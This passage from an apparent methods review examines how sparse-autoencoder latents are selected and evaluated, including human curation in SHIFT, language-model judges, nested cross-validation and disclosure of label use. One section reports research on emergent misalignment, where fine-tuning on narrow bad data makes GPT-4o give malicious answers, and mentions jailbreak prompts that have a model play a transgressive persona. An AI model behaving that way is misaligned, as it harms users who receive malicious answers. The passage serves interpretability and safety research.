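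Matching helps only if the set also contains examples in which the cue and the concept come apart. For backtracking and "wait", a full set has four cells. Wang and colleagues supply the two examples that ordinary data tend to lack, the ones at top right and bottom left:

| | Backtracking | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | "Wait, that's wrong. Try x = 3." | "Please wait by the entrance." |
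| Without "wait" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." | "The museum opens at nine." |

The text at top right is a hard negative: it has the cue but lacks the concept. With equal numbers in all four cells, the AUROC of the "wait" latent from the earlier example drops from 0.925 to 0.5. The backtracking latent stays at 0.89 if the word has no effect on it. A second set reverses the cue by using only the top-right and bottom-left cells, and the "wait" latent has an AUROC of 0 on it. A researcher can select latents on the four-cell set and keep separate reversed examples for the final test. Even 20 reversed examples would be enough to identify a latent that depends entirely on the cue.

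The same person or model should write the texts in all four cells. If a language model writes only the hard negatives, its style becomes a new cue, and Wu and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier showed how much such patterns can reveal. Researchers can't balance a cue they haven't thought of, but Ma and colleagues' insertions and counterexamples are a good way to find new ones. Researchers can add those texts to the set and search again, though the final test will then need new texts. They should also train any comparison probe on the repaired set, since a probe trained on the original could also learn to rely on the word "wait".

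For refusal, the reversed set consists of harmful prompts the model answered and harmless prompts it refused. The unsteered Phi-3 Mini answered many of O'Brien and colleagues' unsafe prompts, so the first group would be easy to fill. It refused few of their safe prompts, so filling the second group would require searching for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

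## What human curation of features adds

A person who reads latents can sometimes separate a cue from a concept without building a balanced contrast set. For example, if one latent fires on "she" and "her" and another fires on hospital wards, anyone who wants to detect nurses knows to keep the hospital latent.

Choosing latents by hand is supervision even though it adds no labelled examples. Someone who keeps or drops each of $k$ latents makes $k$ yes-or-no judgements, which carry at most $k$ bits. Each judgement can have a wider effect than a label on one example, because dropping the "she" latent changes how a classifier treats every text containing the word. The person also relies on knowing what the task is for, which no dataset records.

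### SHIFT: repairing a classifier by reading its latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person removes the latents that a classifier shouldn't be using. They tested it on a linear classifier that used Pythia-70M's activations on short professional biographies, labelled with profession and gender. The training set had only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

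1. For each latent, they estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if the latent's activation $a$ were zero. Running the model again for every latent would be slow, so they approximated the change by $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$, using gradients from ten points between $a$ and zero. This left 67 latents with large effects.
2. They read each of the 67, looking at the web texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most without it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
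3. They set those 55 to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
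| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy should be near 50%, because on balanced data a good profession classifier's predictions are unrelated to gender. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concept vectors.

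The row for latents chosen with gender labels gives the result of using balanced, labelled data to pick 55 of the same 67 latents. Those choices did no better than the person's on profession and 13 points worse on the worst group. So the person's judgements replaced a labelled dataset. Marks and colleagues are right that they used no additional labelled data, but the person still supplied information about gender.

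It is harder to tell how carefully the person had to read. Removing the same number of random latents changed almost nothing, but these seem to have come from the whole dictionary, so that control tests the ranking and the reading together. Removing a random 55 of the 67 latents would have been a better control. In a repeat on Gemma-2-2B, the team judged 43 of 46 latents irrelevant. Removing them raised profession accuracy from 67.7% to only 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 95.0%, level with the oracle. Since the team kept only three latents, deleting all 46 and retraining might have worked nearly as well.

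Marks and colleagues also say that SHIFT does not require knowing the unwanted cue in advance. That is plausible, but they built the biased dataset and inspected the features themselves, so they knew to look for gender. The test would have been fairer if the person inspecting the features had known only that the task was to recognise professions.

### What later versions of SHIFT found

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human curator with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each latent, Claude was given five texts that activated it and five tokens it promoted, and rated how related the latent was to each concept from 0 to 4. Claude often gave 0 to latents that were related, so the team counted any score of 1 or more as a match.

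They measured agreement with their own ratings by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Even these modest figures came after the team had labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where Claude disagreed, so human labels had gone into the automated judge as well.

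The team also tried leaving the judge out and choosing latents by their effect on a probe trained to detect gender. SHIFT scores with and without Claude's filter correlated at 0.81 across SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge from SAEBench because of its cost and possible bias. That is sensible for a benchmark, where gender labels are available, but it replaces human judgement with the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without.

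The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a more damaging result. Ten of the 55 removed latents belong to the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but hasn't yet combined it with its context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the full method before retraining. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% profession accuracy and 58.5% on the worst group.

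The post then deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier without using the SAE. This classifier reaches 93.7%, with 89.2% on the worst group. These figures match SHIFT with retraining, but the new classifier uses layer 1, whereas SHIFT's uses layer 4. At layer 4, deleting the words gives only 86.5%. Someone with only the biased biographies couldn't have known that layer 1 was better, so matching SHIFT depends on a choice that requires balanced labels. Even so, the post makes a good case that this task is too easy to show whether SHIFT can remove anything subtler than a set of words.

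### From 2.1 million latents to ten personas

People can also read latents at the end of a pipeline, after graded experiments have filtered them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They searched GPT-4o for latents responsible for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad car advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

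| Stage | Latents left | Judgement that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rank latents by how much their activation rose after the bad training | 1,000 of 2.1 million | Which 44 prompts to use, and which models are misaligned |
| Steer GPT-4o with each latent at one strength | 40 | Verdicts of a grader model on the answers |
| Find the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or fewer, and grade again | 10 | The same verdicts, and a definition of incoherence |
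| Read what activates each latent and name it | 10 | Interpretation by people and by OpenAI's o3 model |

Most of the supervision comes from the grader. It uses a written rubric to rate how evil an answer is from 1 to 5, and answers that score 4 or 5 count as misaligned. The rubric excludes obvious satire, as well as a desire for power when the question invites one, unless the answer involves harm. A stricter or looser rubric could have changed which latents were selected. If the second stage used all 44 prompts for every latent, it needed at least 44,000 graded answers.

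The grading greatly changed the result. The strongest latent for steering, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", ranked 10th in the first stage. Three more, all related to sarcasm, were in the top 100, but the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. Two of those six are named "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", and someone searching 1,000 descriptions for signs of malice would probably have skipped both.

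A wrong name wouldn't affect the steering results, because the naming came last, whereas a misread latent in SHIFT changes the classifier. The team also tested the main name on further data, which supports a name better than a few texts that seem to fit it. They used o3-mini to pick out the jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a transgressive character. Latent 10 separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

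Wang and colleagues acknowledge that starting with prompts known to expose the misbehaviour gave their method an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the first stage using only the models' fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading down the list might have noticed them. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. The team didn't test the steering stage without a grader, and the repeated ranking still relied on knowing which datasets contained bad advice.

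Judgements from one study can also become selection rules in the next. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks latents in a similar way and takes the 200 with the largest increases in each domain and the 200 with the largest decreases. The researchers then choose among these latents by reading the latents' explanations, and they follow earlier work in giving priority to themes such as jailbreaks, toxic content and sarcasm. This saves time, but if they find sarcasm again after giving it priority, that is weak evidence that it matters.

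### Language models as readers

A language model that describes or judges latents supplies the same kind of supervision at lower cost. It learned what toxicity and extraversion mean from text written by people, and its prompt specifies which concept to look for. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, to write contrast pairs and judge the steered answers, with people checking as a second step. What Qwen3 had learned about extraversion therefore influenced both the pairs and the judgements, although Zhang, Wang and Su say that their method for finding personality latents avoids large-scale labelling, whether manual or automatic.

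Four studies from 2026 compared the judgements of language models with those of people:

- In *Less is Enough* (2026), two annotators confirmed 84% of a sample of latents that GPT-4o-mini had picked as relevant to detecting toxicity, and 85% of those picked for judging the quality of responses. The sample contained only latents the model had selected, so it can't show how many relevant ones the model missed.
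- In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge model described the effect of steering and marked the outputs that showed it. Against a human annotator's labels for 191 outputs, it had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98. The annotator saw the judge's description first, so this measures whether the effect was present and not whether a person would have described it the same way.
- In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's predictions of when 30 latents would fire matched those of three people 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74.
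- In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system and two annotators decided whether explanations of 40 latents were good enough. The system agreed with one annotator on 95% of decisions and with the other on 92.5%. The two annotators also agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

The models seem most reliable when the question is narrow, such as whether a text shows a stated effect. They may find it harder to decide whether a latent belongs to a concept, which is the decision required for curation. In the automated SHIFT, Claude agreed only modestly with people on this. The choice of judge also matters. When *From Input to Output* replaced its judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, about one in five pass-or-fail decisions changed on the score more sensitive to the judge.

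### Whether filtering by hand is a fair use

In 2025, in the comments under Google DeepMind's post on its disappointing probing results, Marks, who had led the work on SHIFT, objected to treating those results as a test of SAEs. The experiments used labelled data to choose a small set of latents, and nobody used the latents' meanings. Marks thought even a perfect dictionary might not help such a probe generalise. In his view, a fair test would have a person use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones to allow and which to block.

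The SHIFT results give this argument some support. Marks and colleagues tried to do the same thing with neurons and gave up, because almost none were readable enough to judge. Choosing neurons with gender labels also worked poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5%. The dictionary let the person apply their knowledge by giving them a list of parts to accept or reject, which an ordinary probe doesn't offer because it is a single direction. On this view, human filtering is a legitimate use of an SAE, and forbidding it to keep the method unsupervised would be odd.

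Even a fair use of supervision should be compared with other uses of the same effort. One participant in the exchange doubted that Marks's problem would arise in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead create data that separates the cue from the concept. This objection is strong for gender and profession, because a team could find or write biographies of male nurses and female professors, and deleting the gendered words was easier still.

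Marks accepted that the success of word deletion made the task less impressive and lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder ones. His remaining argument concerns cases where it is hard to make data that separate two behaviours. For example, one model might tell people what it believes, while another tells them what they already think is correct. If raters can't tell when they are wrong, both models get the same labels, and more labelling repeats the fault. A person reading latents might still see one that represents the rater's opinion. This hasn't yet been shown with SHIFT, since it was tested on a cue that people recognise at once.

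### What the same hours would achieve elsewhere

What human curation adds depends on the data the labeller has. At two minutes per latent, reading 67 latents takes about two and a quarter hours. In that time, someone who needs 20 seconds per biography could label about 400 of them for gender. If all 400 come from the biased set, the work is wasted, because every man in that set is a professor and every woman a nurse. If they come from the balanced set, 400 labels might well be enough to train a good classifier. Reading latents has an advantage over labelling the biased set, because the web texts shown to the reader include women who are professors and men who are nurses.

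Of the studies here, the word-deletion experiment comes closest to comparing methods at equal effort, but it doesn't time either one. Writing a list of pronouns and titles is presumably faster than judging 67 latents, but it requires knowing that gender is the problem, which reading latents might reveal. Wang and colleagues, who tried both SAEs and simpler methods, say they made progress faster with SAEs, but this is an impression they didn't measure.

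Researchers could measure what curating latents adds by giving two groups the same biased data, task description and number of hours. One group would read and filter latents, while the other would label, edit or write examples. Neither group would know the cue in advance or see the balanced test set, and time spent on failed attempts would count toward the hours. At least one task should have a cue that deleting a list of words can't remove, since word deletion would probably work best on biographies.

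## How to report label use and control for it

Counting a curator's hours is one part of recording every decision that depended on labels or judgement. Researchers in genetics, neuroscience and machine learning worked out how to do this after their fields had published inflated results.

### Three fields that met the problem earlier

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Around 2000, several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, traced much of this success to choosing the genes using every sample and then cross-validating only the classifier built on them. On 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each, a rule using three genes had an apparent error of 6.5%. When Ambroise and McLachlan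 chose the genes again inside each fold, the error was about 15%, even with more than seven genes. One group had split its samples into training and test sets, but only after choosing the genes, so the split didn't remove the bias.

The same problem is larger in brain scans, where researchers choose from around 100,000 small cubes of brain, called voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this kind of leakage double dipping. They chose voxels using all of their scans, trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified which task a person was doing with over 90% accuracy, but they got about the same accuracy when they put random numbers through the same steps. When they chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy fell to chance on both the random numbers and the real task,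 though they could still decode the category of object the person was looking at with about 75% accuracy. They recommend choosing voxels on one part of the data and testing on another, or choosing them by a criterion that is statistically independent of the result.

In machine learning, this mistake often goes unnoticed in a "preliminary study" that chooses a few settings using the whole dataset. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier with only two settings, both on all the data and separately inside each fold. Tuning on all the data made the estimated error rate lower on all 13 of their benchmarks, by 1.19 percentage points on the breast cancer benchmark. Competing classifiers often differ by no more than that. They recommend treating tuning as part of training and repeating it in every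 fold.

Another of Cawley and Talbot's experiments is closer to hidden supervision. Many studies had tuned on five training sets and used the median settings everywhere. Cawley and Talbot repeated this on artificial data, using no test examples in the tuning. The scores were still too good, because the median settings from five training sets are better than one training set could have supplied, and the scores didn't account for this extra help from labels.

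Researchers have kept making these errors even after they became known. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes the gene-selection bias as well known and cites several papers that still had it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists circular analysis as one of the ten.

### Nested selection, step by step

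The remedy from genetics and machine learning is nested selection, or nested cross-validation. Suppose a researcher wants a latent that detects medical advice in chat messages and has 600 labelled messages.

1. Divide the messages into five outer folds of 120. Keep messages from the same conversation in the same fold, since near-copies on both sides of a split also leak.
2. Set one fold aside.
3. Divide the other 480 messages into inner folds. For every combination of settings, such as layer and the way of pooling tokens, rank the latents on most of the inner folds and score the winner on the one left out. Rotate, average, and keep the combination with the best average.
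4. With those settings, rank the latents again on all 480 messages. Fix the winner, and its threshold if it needs one.
5. Score that latent on the 120 messages, once. If the score is disappointing, it stays disappointing.
6. Repeat for the other four folds. Report the average, the spread and the latent chosen each time.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, not how well any one latent does. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that different folds will usually pick gene sets with few genes in common, and the same could easily happen with latents after feature splitting. The average can be good even if all five folds choose different latents. To get a latent to use, the researcher runs the procedure once more on all 600 messages.

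This takes less compute for SAEs than for most methods. If the dictionary was trained without labels, it doesn't need retraining in each fold. The researcher can compute every latent's activation on every message once, store the results and do the rest as arithmetic. Even a search by steering can reuse its outputs, because the response to a prompt under a given latent is the same whichever fold the prompt is in. Testing O'Brien and colleagues' 52 candidates on 250 prompts takes 13,000 responses, which can be generated once and used in every fold.

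Human curation is the exception because someone who has read the latents for the first fold can't forget them before the second. A pipeline with a human reader therefore needs a test set that the reader has never seen.

### A table of every choice

Nested selection keeps selection from inflating the score, but readers also need to know where labels entered. A table with one row per choice shows this. The example below is for an invented pipeline whose headline claim is "Our unsupervised method discovers a medical-advice feature with an AUROC of 0.94". The pipeline uses a single split, with 300 messages for searching, 100 for validation and 200 for testing.

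| Choice | Outcome | Options | Labels or judgements used | Score | Test set seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to keep | 600 | 660 messages | Labels from two annotators | Agreement | Yes |
| SAE training text | General web text | 1 | None | – | No |
| Sparsity (L0) | 80 | 4 | None | Decoder similarity | No |
| Layer | 12 | 3 | 100 validation messages | AUROC | No |
| Shortlist of latents | Top 10 | 16,384 per layer | 300 search messages | AUROC | No |
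| Final latent | Third on the shortlist | 10 | One person's reading of 10 latents | Apparent meaning | No |
| Pooling over tokens | Maximum | 2 | 200 test messages | AUROC | Yes |

The first row is easy to forget. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed six colon samples with doubtful labels, the selection bias almost vanished. They point out that any rule will look good once the difficult samples are gone. Dropping the 60 messages on which the annotators disagreed makes the test easier in the same way.

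A headline that matches the table would read:

> We used 600 labelled messages and one person's reading of ten latents to choose one latent from an SAE trained without labels. This latent detects medical advice with an AUROC of 0.94 on 200 messages whose labels two annotators agreed on. We also used those 200 messages to choose between two ways of pooling tokens, so the AUROC may be slightly high.

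This claim is longer and less exciting. A reader can work out from the table that the leak probably adds less than 0.01, since there were only two options. It would be better still to choose the pooling on the validation messages and label 200 new messages, keeping the difficult ones. The claim could then include the fact that finding the latent took 400 labelled messages, and its last sentence could be dropped.

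If a language model does any of the judging, the table should include a line that names the model and gives its prompt. The subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to pipeline choices. Another line should list whatever the researchers tried and dropped. For example, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on SAEs for a model of molecular structure, reports that an earlier design, which compared the most and least stable latents, found no difference, and explains why the design changed. Knowing about the abandoned design should make readers trust the later result a little less. The paper also gives the range of latents it sampled, how many passed its screen (141 of 150) and the threshold for calling one interpretable.

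### What each control rules out

| Control | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test set | A score raised by choices made on the test examples | New labels, good for one use |
| Shuffled labels, with the whole search rerun | A score that the search could reach by luck | Dozens or hundreds of extra searches |
| Random dictionary | Crediting training for what a search through any long list would achieve | Little for detection, a training run for steering |
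| Supervised baseline with the same labels | Crediting the SAE for what the labels alone would achieve | Minutes to fit, plus as much tuning as the SAE had |
| Results for every layer and sparsity | Presenting an unusual best case as typical | Scoring every dictionary, and a page of appendix |

A shuffled-label test asks how often the pipeline would do this well if the labels meant nothing. The researcher assigns the existing labels to messages at random, reruns every choice that depends on them, and records the final score. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ scored at least as high as the real run, the p-value is

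$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the real labels, $p$ is 0.01. Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the colon labels 20 times and ran their gene selection on each shuffle. With eight genes, the uncorrected error averaged about 10%, even though the shuffled labels carried no information. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the estimate was between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing gives on those classes.

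Shuffling the labels is also a quick way to find bugs. On shuffled labels, the held-out AUROC should average about 0.5. If it averages 0.6, test examples are leaking into some choice, even if nobody knows which one. The check is much slower if a person has to read the latents, since reading ten latents for each of 99 shuffles, at two minutes a latent, takes 33 hours.

Passing is weak evidence, though, because a latent that tracks a cue such as drug names would pass easily. Detecting such a latent requires a repaired contrast set.

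The last control, reporting every score rather than only the best, needs the least new work and is probably the easiest to skip. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* ran ten common classifiers on microarray data, some with several settings or gene selections, and measured how much better the results look when a researcher reports only the best. It calls the effect drastic. For the invented pipeline, the report should give scores for all 12 dictionaries, which come from three layers at four sparsities each. If the other 11 score around 0.75, a reader should know that before trying the method on another model.

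In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to try many settings: a real pattern ought to appear under most of them. They also warn against choosing settings because the results agree with what the researcher already believes. A researcher who keeps the dictionary whose latents look most sensible is clearly doing this, and a count of labelled examples would not show it.

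### Matching the controls to the claim

Few papers need all five controls, because the evidence depends on what the paper claims.

"This latent detects medical advice" is a claim about performance, so its truth doesn't depend on how many labels were used to find the latent. It should be tested on fresh data that includes the difficult messages, as well as examples where the concept appears without its likely cues or the cues appear without the concept. Comparing the latent with a probe would be useful context, but the claim can be true even if the probe does better.

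"We found this latent without labels" is a claim about how the latent was found, so no test score can establish it. The evidence is the table, where every row before the final scoring has to have "none" under labels and judgements, including the row for whoever read the latents. In the invented pipeline, only the rows for the training text and the sparsity qualify, so the researcher could say only that the dictionary was trained and its sparsity set without labels.

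A claim that a latent beats a probe requires the equal-label baseline. The invented pipeline used all 600 messages somewhere, so the probe should get them on the same terms, including the same 200 for choosing its pooling. On 200 test messages, an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a lead of 0.01 means little unless the researcher compares the two methods on the same messages and reports an interval for the difference. If the paper also claims that the latent won because the SAE had learned the concept, it needs the random-dictionary baseline as well.

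### Proposals for disclosure

Readers often can't tell which of these claims a paper's evidence supports. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, describe a similar problem in unsupervised domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled images from one source must adapt to unlabelled images from another. They cite seven papers that used target labels for tuning, which the method is supposed to do without, and eight whose tuning procedure is unclear.

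Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage, which they consider a lower bound. One of their eight types of leakage is choosing features on the training and test data together. In their case study of models that predict civil war, complex methods had seemed far better than logistic regression, but correcting the leaks removed the advantage. They propose a "model info sheet", a form with 21 questions on which researchers must argue that their results are free of each type of leakage.

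Such a form would have caught the pooling row in the invented table. But it was designed to detect leakage, so a team that picked its latent using 400 separate labelled messages could probably answer all 21 questions honestly and still call the method unsupervised.

A position paper on computer vision deals with that gap more directly. Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, asks authors to specify which parts of a pipeline are label-free and which depend on human supervision or on assumptions about the data. His checklist has six rows:

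- whether the method relies on a pretrained model
- whether that model stays frozen
- what data it was trained on
- how people collected and filtered the data
- which variations, such as mirror images, the training teaches the model to ignore
- whether anyone tuned the pretraining on the evaluation data

The first row applies to every SAE. A refusal latent, for example, exists partly because people earlier taught the chat model to refuse. But the checklist has no place for the number of labelled examples or the number of options tried, so latent selection also needs something like the table above.

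### Whether curating data is supervision

Lao also claims more broadly that choosing the data is itself a form of human supervision. Photographers put the subject in the middle of the frame, and an image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures without labels still learns from those choices. His best evidence is DINO, a family of vision models trained without labels. Their accuracy on a standard test improves with more pictures of single objects and drops when the extra pictures are more generic. The choice of data also affects SAEs, since further training on chat data closed about half of the gap in Smith and colleagues' harmful-request test.

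So curation matters. The trouble with calling it supervision is that people wrote all the text and somebody chose all the datasets, so no SAE would count as unsupervised and the word would exclude nothing. Lao anticipates the objection that every pipeline involves human choices. He agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, and replies that this makes it more important to state them. That is a good defence of disclosure, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to use the word. (He says he isn't challenging the accepted definition of unsupervised learning.)

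A narrower test keeps the word useful. It applies the earlier rule for counting labels to every choice, so a choice fails if it would have to be made again for a new concept. General web text and a sparsity set by decoder similarity pass, because they would be the same for medical advice and for baseball. The layer, the shortlist, the final latent and a curator's reading all fail, as does training an SAE on texts picked by their reward. The conversations that O'Brien and colleagues added to their training text are a borderline case, because they chose them to resemble safety benchmarks but would presumably have wanted them for many other features of a chat model. Borderline cases can go into the table with a sentence of explanation.

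### Whether anyone requires it

It is unclear whether any interpretability benchmark or conference requires authors to disclose label use. The proposals are voluntary. Lao, whose paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, compares his checklist to the short statements that papers already make about computing resources and says he doesn't intend it as a new hurdle. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers, still describes model info sheets as a proposal. Some interpretability researchers do know this literature, though, since *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan.

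A benchmark could probably introduce a reporting rule more easily than a conference could. SAEBench already fixes the labels for its own tests, including those that train a probe on the latents. Its tests can't show what a team did before submitting its SAE, so a submission form would only have to cover how many SAEs the team trained, how it chose this one, and whether it looked at SAEBench scores before choosing.
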